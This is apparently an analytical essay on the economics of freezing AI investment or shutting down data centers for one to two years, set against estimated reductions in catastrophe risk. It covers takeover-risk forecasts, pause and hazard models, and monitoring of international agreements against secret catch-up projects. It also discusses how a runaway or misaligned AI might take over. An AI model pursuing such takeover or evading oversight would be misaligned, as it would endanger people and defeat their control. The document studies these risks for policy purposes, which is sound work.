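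How long the gap lasts depends on how AI affects growth. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, distinguishes a one-time rise in the level of output from a lasting increase in its growth rate. Suppose AI adds half a percentage point a year to GDP growth for ten years and nothing after that. GDP ends up 5 percent higher with or without the freeze, but the delayed economy gets there two years late. Over the whole period, it loses two years of a 5 percent gain, or 10 percent of a year's GDP, about $3.4 trillion. If AI raises growth permanently, the gap never closes unless the delayed economy later grows faster.

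Growth might speed up after a freeze, because engineers could keep designing better chips during it and companies could install them as soon as it ended. Under an investment freeze, people would also keep finding uses for existing AI, and You and Bye think AI revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. An investment freeze would therefore postpone only part of g, while an operating shutdown would postpone nearly all of it and could set some companies back further.

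A new technology can lower productivity before it raises it, because companies first pay to reorganize their work and data and benefit only later. If many American companies are at that stage, a freeze would reduce output only slightly in its first year, but some companies would have paid for changes they could not yet use. The formula measures only output, so it leaves out harms such as deaths from delayed medical progress.

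### How large the gains might be

In January 2026, the IMF estimated that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth in the medium term, depending mainly on how fast companies adopt it. Barhoumi and colleagues explain why even very capable AI might add little. If an architect designs a house in a minute but builders still take eight months to put it up, the family moves in only slightly sooner. They expect growth to depend more on how many tasks AI can do than on how well it does each one.

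In the earlier formula, if AI is hard to replace with other inputs, then other inputs are also hard to replace with AI. In that case, cutting AI services by 90 percent reduces output by 4.3 percent, but multiplying them by ten raises it by less than 0.5 percent. If AI is easy to replace, the same cut reduces output by only 0.7 percent, while the tenfold increase raises it by 2.2 percent. So if a shutdown would be ruinous because nothing can replace AI, delaying its expansion should sacrifice fairly little output. If other inputs can easily replace AI, a shutdown should do less damage, but a delay should sacrifice more.

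Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, expect much larger gains. They infer them from what companies spend, on the assumption that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle would not invest so much unless they expected to at least break even. The calculation has three steps:

- They estimate the companies' capital before the boom. The five invested $155 billion in 2022, and AI equipment loses about a quarter of its value each year. If that spending only replaced what wore out, they owned $620 billion of capital.
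- They add up investment from 2024 to 2027, which comes to $2,452 billion.
- They ask how much more productive the AI sector must have become to justify that investment. The answer is (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75, or about 2.7 times as productive.

They then assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and the same chance in 2030. AI makes GDP 5.4 percent larger by 2030 if neither jump happens, 19.7 percent larger if one does, and 58.2 percent larger if both do. They call these the moderate, transformative and singularity scenarios.

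The table applies the delay formula to these scenarios and to lower estimates, including one by Daron Acemoglu that Wachter and Wachter cite.

| Estimate | Points added to yearly growth | GDP lower after a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, in Wachter and Wachter | 0.07 | 0.1% |
| IMF, January 2026 | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.6% |
| Wachter and Wachter, moderate | 0.8 | 1.6% |
| Wachter and Wachter, transformative | 2.8 | 5.4% |
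| Wachter and Wachter, singularity | 8.3 | 15% |

### Does investment reveal the gains?

Spending on data centers reflects what managers believe, and managers can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this, citing the late 1990s, when telecom companies laid far more fiber than customers then needed. They also note that companies in a race may each invest as though they will win. When Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company separately, as though it would be the only survivor, the implied jump in productivity still ranged from 2 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. But if only one or two of the five succeed, much of the others' investment will add little to GDP.

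A company can also have good reasons to make an investment that does nothing for the economy. If Alphabet spends $100 billion to stop a rival's chatbot from taking its advertising business, the investment may pay for itself without anyone producing more. Investment is therefore a weaker guide to GDP than to profits.

The numbers are uncertain. Nearly half of the $2,452 billion is Wachter and Wachter's own forecast for 2027, since no company had published one. Applying their method only to 2024 through 2026 lowers the productivity jump from 2.7 times to about 2 times. They also define the AI sector broadly enough that the $155 billion of early investment includes Amazon's warehouses. In their model, the sector produces about $2.3 trillion a year after 2027, roughly nine times what customers now pay for generative AI.

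The two larger scenarios have even less evidence. Wachter and Wachter chose a 50 percent chance of each further jump because it represents maximum uncertainty. They did not base that choice on investment through 2027, so that investment doesn't support the claim that the transformative scenario is the most likely. Their moderate scenario matches the top of the IMF's range, which makes a loss of up to about 1.6 percent of GDP a sensible planning figure for a two-year delay. The larger losses are still possible, and people who expect AI to become powerful enough to be catastrophic have particular reason to take them seriously.

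Even the moderate figure is probably too high for an investment freeze. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a jump in productivity raises the AI sector's output by 93 percent before companies add capital, and by 169 percent once they have finished investing, so more than half of the gain requires no new data centers. If a freeze postponed only the rest, the loss in the moderate scenario would fall from 1.6 to about 0.7 percent of GDP. The loss would be higher if owners could not replace worn-out chips, or if the next breakthrough required more computing power than companies already had.

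## Whether a one- to two-year freeze lowers the risk

The benefit of a freeze is the amount by which it makes a catastrophe less likely:

expected risk reduction = probability without a freeze − probability with one

If the risk is 10 percent without a freeze and 8 percent with one, the freeze lowers it by two percentage points. Forecasters and researchers have published many estimates of the risk without a freeze. Hardly anyone has estimated the risk with one, and most of the evidence about it comes from economic models.

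### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Published estimates of the risk from AI range from below 1 percent to 75 percent. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants debated each other's forecasts for months. The median "superforecaster", someone with an exceptional record of predicting world events, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023 and got medians of 5 to 10 percent, depending on the wording, for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Samotsvety Forecasting, a small group of experienced forecasters, combined its members' views in 2022 and put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent.

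The 75 percent figure comes from an August 2026 worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI forecasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses that example as a starting point.

These estimates are for different events. The 75 percent applies to a rapid "takeoff" that has already begun and that nobody slows down. The lower estimates cover all possible futures, including ones in which nobody builds such powerful AI or governments regulate it well. Most of the lower estimates also predate the rapid progress of the past two years. All of the estimates are judgments, because no AI catastrophe of this kind has ever happened.

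The risk with a freeze is harder to judge because forecasters must also guess whether companies and other countries would comply, what researchers would learn in the time gained, and how fast development would resume afterwards.

It may be easier to estimate what fraction of the risk a freeze would remove, but the size of the reduction also depends on the starting risk, which people disagree about. Removing a fifth of the risk lowers it by 1 percentage point if it starts at 5 percent, and by 15 points if it starts at 75 percent.

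### What people could do with the time

Safety researchers could use a freeze to find better ways to test models, understand what happens inside them, and train them to do what their developers intend. Governments could hire inspectors, pass liability laws and negotiate with each other.

In *d/acc*, Buterin puts more weight on defenses that would help even if some AI turned against people. He considers how an AI might take over and proposes countering hacking with secure software, an engineered plague with air filtering and fast vaccines, and mass persuasion with better tools for judging claims. He argues that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

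That would hold only if a freeze caused the mobilization. Stopping construction would not by itself add safety researchers, so Congress would have to pay for the work or companies would have to reassign people to it.

Safety research would also have to speed up when more people and money went into it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, companies developed vaccines in less than a year, compared with a previous record of about four years, but they relied on decades of earlier research. Gan's model assumes strongly diminishing returns: a company that moves all of its computing power into safety research, 20 times the usual share, learns only 2.7 times as fast.

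A factor of a hundred is more believable for neglected defenses, such as filtering the air in public buildings, because governments spend so little on them now that they could multiply that spending many times. It is much less believable for research on AI models, which needs computing power and perhaps access to more capable models than exist today. Buterin's own pause button would switch off industrial hardware, including the hardware that safety researchers use.

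### The danger of standing still and of moving on

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model of one AI company to work out when slowing down makes it safer. He separates two sources of danger. "State hazard" comes from running a model that already exists, and it builds up every month. "Step hazard" is the danger of creating a more capable model whose behavior nobody yet knows, and it builds up with each advance. Safety knowledge reduces both:

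monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

If the hazards over the whole period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent.

Gan applies this to the AI Futures Project's example. The takeoff starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed, the takeoff takes 18 months, and computing power doubles every six months. The total risk is 75 percent, and about three-quarters of that risk comes in the last three months, when the models are most capable.

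A pause stops step hazard only for as long as it lasts, because the company still has to take the same steps later. State hazard continues throughout. If computing power does not grow and nobody learns anything, a pause therefore only adds exposure:

added hazard = length of the pause × state hazard

A useless 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, when models are still fairly safe, would raise the risk of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points. Holding the most capable model for one month at the end of the takeoff, without learning anything, would carry a 45 percent chance of catastrophe.

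The result changes if computing power keeps growing during the pause. After a year, the company has four times as much, so it spends less time at the later, more dangerous stages. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the very start then lowers the risk by 4.7 points, even if no one learns anything from it. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk. The early benefit depends on his assumption that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous. If it does, the benefit could disappear.

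Pauses lower the risk far more when safety research works. In Gan's main scenario, a company that pauses for the first 12 months and moves its research computing into safety cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Earlier pauses usually lower the risk more because the knowledge gained protects more of the later development. If more capable models make safety research three times as productive and half of early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to start is month 9, but waiting until then lowers the risk by only about three percentage points more than pausing immediately.

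These are calibrated models, not measurements. Gan assumes that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. He chose that rate to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that a regime of outside risk assessments and caps would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. He treats that regime as a year's pause without growth in computing power. Because the model is built on the Project's judgment, it cannot be evidence that pauses work, but it can help show what else would have to be true if that judgment is right.

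### What an investment freeze would do in this model

An investment freeze resembles Gan's case without growth in computing power, because companies could not install new chips. Companies could still develop more capable models on their existing chips, though more slowly, so the freeze would not be a pause. A cap on research computing, or the ban on advanced development that Sanders now wants, would come closer to the pauses Gan studied.

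Gan's equations give a rough estimate of a freeze's effect, though he did not model one. If computing power stops growing at the start of the takeoff and later resumes its usual growth from the same level, a one-year freeze delays the end of the takeoff by about 7 months and a two-year freeze by about 12. These figures use Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. The table shows the resulting risk if safety research keeps its usual 5 percent of computing power. The last two columns scale all the danger down to match a 5 percent starting risk.

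| Productivity of safety research | One-year freeze, starting risk 75% | Two-year freeze, starting risk 75% | One-year freeze, starting risk 5% | Two-year freeze, starting risk 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in Gan's main scenario | 63% | 60% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Half of that | 72% | 75% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Zero | 81% | 88% | 5.9% | 7.5% |

If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a two-year freeze removes a fifth to a third of the risk. If the research is half as productive, the freeze doesn't change the risk, and if the research is useless, the freeze increases the risk by keeping dangerous models in use for longer. Even in the best case, the second year adds little, because the models are more capable by then and each extra month of use is more dangerous.

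The table may overstate the freeze's benefit, because safety research in Gan's model depends on its share of computing power and not on the amount. A freeze on new chips would probably slow safety research too. On the other hand, Buterin hopes people will respond to a freeze by putting more effort into safety, and the calculation leaves out any benefit from that because it assumes nobody does.

A company could move computing power from customers to safety research without a freeze. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates that doing this, mostly early in the takeoff, would cut a 75 percent risk to 51 percent, or a 25 percent risk to 14 percent. New capabilities would arrive on the same dates, but customers would lose 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the takeoff. The risk would fall by more than it does under the investment freeze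 in the table, and builders and chipmakers would keep their orders.

An operating shutdown would also remove most of the state hazard, since a model that isn't running can do little harm. Buterin similarly argues that cutting computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide whether people win a fast-moving fight against a runaway AI. This is the strongest argument for a shutdown, but it applies to an emergency. If no dangerous model is running yet, a shutdown would mainly give researchers more time, and they would have very little computing power to work with.

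### Pausing alone and pausing together

An American freeze would not stop other countries. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a rival that starts six months behind the leader and keeps going at full speed. If the leader stops completely, the rival catches up in 12 months.

Catching up takes twice as long as the original lead because the rival gets much of its progress by copying the leader. Once the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy. In a simplified version of the model with constant research speeds,

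catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is the rival's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research. A ratio of 2 means that u is about 3.9, so about 80 percent of the rival's progress comes from copying. If the rival did all its own research at a constant speed, it would catch up in six months.

By this estimate, the United States could unilaterally halt AI development for one year but not for two. An investment freeze could last longer because American research would continue. In Gan's model, the rival's own research starts at 13 percent of the leader's speed at the same capability and doubles in speed every year. After two years, it would be about half as fast as a leader whose computing power had not grown. The American lead would shrink, but the rival would not overtake the United States.

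Gan estimates a global risk of 80 percent if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone would lower it to 29 percent, and a 12-month pause by both would lower it to 27 percent, if safety research continues. The advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer, and after 24 months the risk would fall to 7 percent.

These results all assume that the first country to finish the takeoff ends the danger from both countries' AIs, perhaps by using its own AI to defend everyone. If each country's AI instead remains dangerous until that country finishes its own takeoff, the risk is 99 percent if the countries race, 94 percent if only the leader pauses, and 79 percent if both pause for 24 months. The choice between these assumptions affects the risk more than whether the other country joins a one-year pause, and there is little evidence about which assumption is more accurate.

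Either country might also be tempted to cheat on a mutual pause. If both keep adding chips during the pause, a secret project can catch up faster the later it starts. The rival would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. The leader would have less time to notice and respond, so inspections would have to become more intensive and more expensive.

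In Gan's example, both countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring until month 18.9, so a one-year agreement would last but a two-year one would break down before its end. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep an agreement going until month 31.8. If both sides also committed to the same safety research and verified it, an agreement would last until month 25.5 at the original cost. Gan invented the values that the two governments place on winning and on cooperating, so these dates are illustrative.

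Growth in computing power causes this problem, which is an argument for pausing research and also adding no more chips. If both countries did this, a secret project would take as long to catch up in the second year as in the first.

An agreement is harder to keep when the rival has as much computing power as the leader. A rival six months behind in capability could then catch up in 4.4 months, and at Gan's baseline monitoring cost neither side would find an agreement worth keeping.

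### How a freeze could fail or raise the risk

Companies could evade a freeze by training models abroad or by spreading the work over many sites too small for the law to cover. Governments could also exempt their own projects. Buterin thinks armed forces are the most likely cause of a superintelligent AI disaster, so a freeze that exempted military systems would leave much of the danger he worries about. Large data centers are hard to hide, though, because they draw so much power.

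**Efficiency gains.** Korinek and McKelvey's figures imply that better software made each chip about eight times as productive in 2025. At that pace, software would make up for a 90 percent cut in computing power in about 13 months, and a 99 percent cut in a little over two years. Software would probably improve more slowly after such a cut, since researchers need chips to test it. But if research speed is proportional to the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, AI research would continue at about a third of its speed after a 90 percent cut and a tenth after a 99 percent cut, provided researchers could use the remaining computing power.

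Gan cites the AI Futures Project's warning that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff in AI capabilities once the agreement ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists the same danger in his broader argument about the best time to build superintelligence. The danger would be greatest after a shutdown of data centers, because companies could switch all their idle chips back on in a single day. After an investment freeze, chip shortages would slow the takeoff if chipmakers had postponed new factories. A government could also lift either kind of freeze in stages.

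A domestic rule that slows AI development at the wrong time can reduce the risk from one country's AI but increase the risk to the world. In Gan's model, a cap on monthly risk slows the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff. It lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent, but with a rival racing, it raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. The leader spends longer with very capable models while the rival, whose safety research is weaker, catches up. A freeze that began only after clear warning signs could have the same problem. Buterin wants to save his pause button for such a moment, but in Gan's model, slowing down earlier is mostly better.

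### Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI down without a freeze. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed that after training a more capable model, a company wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. Construction would continue, and existing AI services would keep running.

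A 60-day waiting period for each new model would delay AI by much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes pacing could provide. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and found that it would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The delays add up over several generations of models, but researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly less capable, which limits the total delay.

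Anthropic has so far committed to 14 days, which Gould and Bostock estimate would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

The calculation above suggests that a two-year investment freeze would delay the end of the takeoff by about 12 months, at a cost of 1.2 to 1.4 percent of GDP a year. A 60-day wait would provide about a third of that delay at almost no cost to the wider economy. The two estimates come from different models, so the comparison is rough, but the difference in cost is large.

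Gan's work suggests one reason for caution about the wait. The closest equivalent in his model is a rule that makes researchers use older AI models. This rule adds most of its delay late in the takeoff, when extra time is most dangerous. Depending on how safety research works, its effect ranges from a 36-point fall in risk to a 12-point rise. Gan studied a lag of 21 months, so a wait of two or three months should have a much smaller effect in either direction.

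Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that one or two years would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a longer slowdown. If talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

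Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Gan's estimate that a leader could stop for about a year gives some support to both the case for a pause and Amodei's objection. The United States could pause while it negotiated, but not for long without a deal. If Lifland is right about how much time safety research needs, the value of a one- to two-year freeze depends mostly on whether it leads to an agreement that outlasts it.

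## How much risk reduction would justify the cost

A two-year investment freeze would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.02 to 0.09 percentage points to justify the output Americans would lose. If the freeze also shut down running data centers, the required reduction would be 0.04 to 0.23 points. Both ranges are small compared with most experts' estimates of the risk. But if powerful AI would soon cure aging, the deaths of people it would have saved without the delay would be a greater loss than the lost output. Each year of delay would then require a further reduction of about 0.65 points.

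### Adding up the cost

A freeze would reduce American output in three ways:

- The slump. Companies invest less and households spend less. In the low case this costs 0.9 percent of GDP a year, which is Furman's result scaled up to a broad freeze. In the high case it costs 2 percent in the first year, as Bloomberg's simulation suggests, and 3 percent in the second. By 2002, after the technology bust, American GDP was about 3 percent below where annual growth of 3 percent would have taken it.
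- Lost AI services, under an operating shutdown only. These cost 0.7 percent of GDP a year if AI is easy to replace. They cost 4.5 percent, including lost foreign sales, if it stays hard to replace throughout.
- Postponed gains. Suppose AI would add between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points a year to growth for ten years. A shutdown postpones all of this, and an investment freeze a little under half.

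The table adds up the losses over all the years in which they occur, as a percentage of one year's GDP.

| | Slump | Lost AI services | Postponed gains | Total | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment freeze, one year | 0.9–2% | 0 | 0.4–3.5% | 1.3–5.5% | $0.4–1.9 trillion |
| Investment freeze, two years | 1.8–5% | 0 | 0.9–7% | 2.7–12% | $0.9–4.1 trillion |
| Freeze with operating shutdown, one year | 0.9–2% | 0.7–4.5% | 1–8% | 2.6–14.5% | $0.9–4.9 trillion |
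| Freeze with operating shutdown, two years | 1.8–5% | 1.4–9% | 2–16% | 5.2–30% | $1.8–10.2 trillion |

Postponed gains make up more than half of the total in every high case, and they are also the least certain part.

Some of these costs overlap, so adding them all up would count some losses twice. All output is somebody's income, so the $95 billion a year of canceled construction is also lost wages for builders, profits for contractors and sales for local shops. The cost of the slump already includes all of it. The $10 trillion fall in share prices is a paper loss, and the costs of the slump and the postponed gains already include the lost output behind it.

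Other losses are transfers between Americans. Suppose Microsoft decides not to buy a $30,000 chip that costs Nvidia $10,000 to make. Nvidia loses $20,000 of profit, but Microsoft keeps its $30,000. The country loses whatever the chip would have produced, which counts among the postponed gains. A county's lost property tax is money that data-center owners keep. A loan default mostly shifts a loss that has already happened from the borrower to the lender, and adds to the total only if banks then lend less to everyone else. But chip sales lost to an export ban are a national loss, because the buyers who keep their money are foreigners.

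The slump and the lost services may also overlap. A company that loses 1 percent of its capacity along with its AI tools, and 1 percent of its orders because customers are poorer, may produce only 1 percent less, so the totals for a shutdown are probably a little too high. But they leave out any banking crisis, the nearly $200 billion a year of value that people get from chatbots beyond what they pay, and the loss of ordinary cloud services, which could cost 12 percent of GDP a year.

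### The break-even rule

Economists value safety by what people will pay for it, or by the extra wages they demand for dangerous work. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is the value of a statistical life (VSL). The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025. The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses $10 million in the March 2025 draft of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*.

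Suppose a freeze costs each of N people C dollars and lowers the probability that everyone dies by Δp. It prevents N × Δp expected deaths, worth N × Δp × VSL, and it costs N × C. The number of people cancels out, so the freeze is worthwhile if the fall in risk is at least

break-even risk reduction = cost per person ÷ VSL

American GDP is about $100,000 per resident, so a loss of 2 percent is about $2,000 each. Dividing that by a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $13 million gives the reduction in each resident's risk of death that would justify the loss, about 0.015 percentage points, or 1 chance in 6,500. A loss of 20 percent would need a reduction of about 0.15 points. With a VSL of $10 million, both required reductions would be 30 percent higher.

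The next table applies the rule to the totals. The last two columns show how much of the risk a freeze would have to remove in the high case. One uses the median superforecaster's 0.4 percent chance of extinction by 2100, and the other uses the 5 percent estimate at the lower end of the survey of AI researchers.

| | Break-even, low case | Break-even, high case | Part of a 0.4% risk | Part of a 5% risk |
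|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment freeze, one year | 0.010 points | 0.042 points | 11% | 0.8% |
| Investment freeze, two years | 0.021 points | 0.092 points | 23% | 1.8% |
| Freeze with operating shutdown, one year | 0.020 points | 0.11 points | 28% | 2.2% |
| Freeze with operating shutdown, two years | 0.040 points | 0.23 points | 58% | 4.6% |

The cost of a freeze therefore matters to people who accept the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.4 percent risk. In the high-cost case, a two-year shutdown would have to remove more than half of that risk to be justified. The true requirement would be higher still, because some of the 0.4 percent is a risk to people living in the 2080s and 2090s, when most of today's taxpayers will be dead. For someone who thinks the risk is 5 percent or more, removing less than a twentieth of it would justify even the most expensive freeze.

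### How much Jones would spend

Jones starts with a given reduction in risk and calculates how much it is worth. At a value of a statistical life of $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is 20 years away, that would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year to remove it. He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans responded to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent by cutting back on economic activity, at a cost of nearly 4 percent of GDP. That response resembles a freeze because people reduced their risk by limiting activity rather than by buying something. But it is weak evidence of how much reducing risk is worth, and Jones sees little sign that the amount of GDP given up was optimal.

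He then builds a model in which spending reduces the risk, but each further dollar removes less of it:

risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, x is the share of GDP spent each year, and α measures how well the spending works. In the main case, δ₀ is 1 percent and any catastrophe happens after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending equal to one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. This case gives no weight to future generations.

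In the model, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the starting risk is 0.5 percent, the best amount is 8.3 percent. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

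These amounts are hard to reconcile with Jones's starting point. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, based on his figure of $85,000 for GDP per person. It lowers risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 at his VSL. The discrepancy appears to arise because his equation compares the safety bought by ten years of spending with the cost of only one year. If both sides cover ten years, the first dollar spent in his main case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the starting risk is above roughly 2.4 percent.

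This makes the 15.8 percent and 8.1 percent results poor support for an expensive freeze, though it does not affect the $100,000 figure or the break-even rule. A freeze also has a roughly fixed cost and an unknown effect. Unlike the spending in the model, it can't be bought a little at a time and stopped when the returns fall.

### How much growth is worth a risk of extinction

An earlier paper helps with the postponed gains. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises living standards by 10 percent for every year people use it, but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He asks when they should switch it off. They should keep using it as long as

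risk per year × value of a year of life ≤ growth per year

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 for the average American, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a year's consumption about $40,000. At first the AI is worth using, since 1 percent times 6 is less than 10 percent. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. When the value of a year of life reaches 10, they should stop.

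How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra money loses value. Economists often describe it with a number, γ. If γ is 1, doubling anyone's income adds the same amount of well-being, however rich they are. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount.

| Curvature (γ) | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
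|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk in Jones's model is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, people should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature. Estimates of AI risk differ by far more than a factor of two, so Jones offers the model as a way to understand the trade-off, not as a verdict on AI. Houlden (2024), *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model so that people can pause to work on safety and the economy can grow without AI. Both changes are realistic, and Houlden finds that growth without AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

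The same rule applies to a freeze whose postponed gains are never recovered. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, permanently losing 1 percent of consumption is as bad as adding about 0.17 percentage points to the risk of death. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, a two-year delay would leave the economy 1.6 percent smaller. If that gap never closed, the freeze would have to cut the risk of death by about 0.27 points to break even. The break-even would be 0.9 points in their transformative scenario and 2.5 points in their singularity scenario. With a γ of 2 or more, those last two figures would be much lower, because the lost consumption would matter little to people in such a rich economy.

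### Does the value of a statistical life apply to extinction?

The VSL is estimated from small risks and small sums, so it cannot be applied unchanged to large ones. At $13 million, avoiding a 10 percent risk of death would be worth $1.3 million, which most people could not pay in a lifetime. This hardly matters for losses of 1 or 2 percent of GDP, but it matters somewhat for a 20 percent loss in a single year, because people would have to give up things they value more. With a γ of 2, such a loss hurts as much as a 25 percent loss would if each dollar lost mattered only as much as the first, so the break-even rises from 0.15 to 0.19 percentage points.

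The distribution of the loss matters more. If total income falls 2 percent because 4 percent of people lose half of theirs, the harm at a γ of 2 is twice as large as if everyone lost 2 percent. The break-even risk reduction would then double, from 0.015 to 0.03 points. Unemployment benefits could undo much of this increase, so a government that compensated laid-off workers could justify a freeze with a smaller fall in risk.

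The rule also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of people, and many people would disagree. Someone who accepts a riskier job for higher pay expects family, friends and country to survive a fatal accident, so the wages of roofers and miners don't show what people would pay to avoid losing all three. That is a reason to think the VSL is too low for extinction. Some catastrophes would also kill fewer people than the rule assumes. If an AI took control but killed nobody, the VSL would not measure the loss at all.

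**Future generations.** The break-even rule counts only people alive today. Jones tests a modest alternative by adding one future generation as large as the present population. He values each future life at twice the remaining life of an average adult, because a newborn has about twice as long to live. That triples the value of survival, so the break-even risk reduction for a 2 percent loss falls from 0.015 to 0.005 percentage points.

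Counting everyone who might ever live would make the benefit of reducing risk large enough to justify almost any sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, see this as a flaw in the argument because democratic governments could not base policy on it. They argue that governments do not need the argument, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is also the better basis for judging a freeze. A person who gives no weight to the distant future can still value a 0.1-percentage-point fall in risk at several thousand dollars.

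### Who pays and who benefits

If a freeze lowers the risk of extinction, everyone in the world benefits, but the costs are concentrated, and some fall on people who have no vote in Congress, such as Taiwanese workers. If the value of a statistical life in each country is 130 times its GDP per person, as it is in the United States at $13 million, the break-even fall in risk in percentage points is the loss as a percentage of GDP divided by 130. For the world as a whole, a first-year loss of 1.3 percent of GDP would require a fall in risk of 0.01 points. Taiwan could lose 16 percent of its GDP, which would require a fall of 0.12 points, about twelve times as large.

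American voters would bear less than half of the world's loss, but the rest of the world would receive most of the benefit. Other countries produce about 2.6 times as much as the United States, so if lives are valued in proportion to income, their lives are together worth 2.6 times as much as American lives. If Americans counted them, the break-even for a $2,000 loss would fall from 0.015 to about 0.004 points. Valuing lives this way is standard in economics but hard to defend ethically, and counting all lives equally would lower the break-even much further.

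People within a country also differ in how much risk they would accept. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and so might accept more risk for it. Those who would gain most from AI may also be willing to risk other people's lives. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept even more.

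### When delay itself costs lives

So far the calculation has counted the benefits of AI only in money. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that the greatest benefit would be longer life. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including aging. He compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without a dangerous operation and has to decide when to have it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk.

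In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch of superintelligence, they would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, which works out to an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now is better than never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33 percent.

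A freeze of one or two years is not a choice between now and never, so his second model is more relevant. In it, safety work reduces the risk of a launch by a fixed fraction each year while people go on dying. The best time to wait, in years, is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

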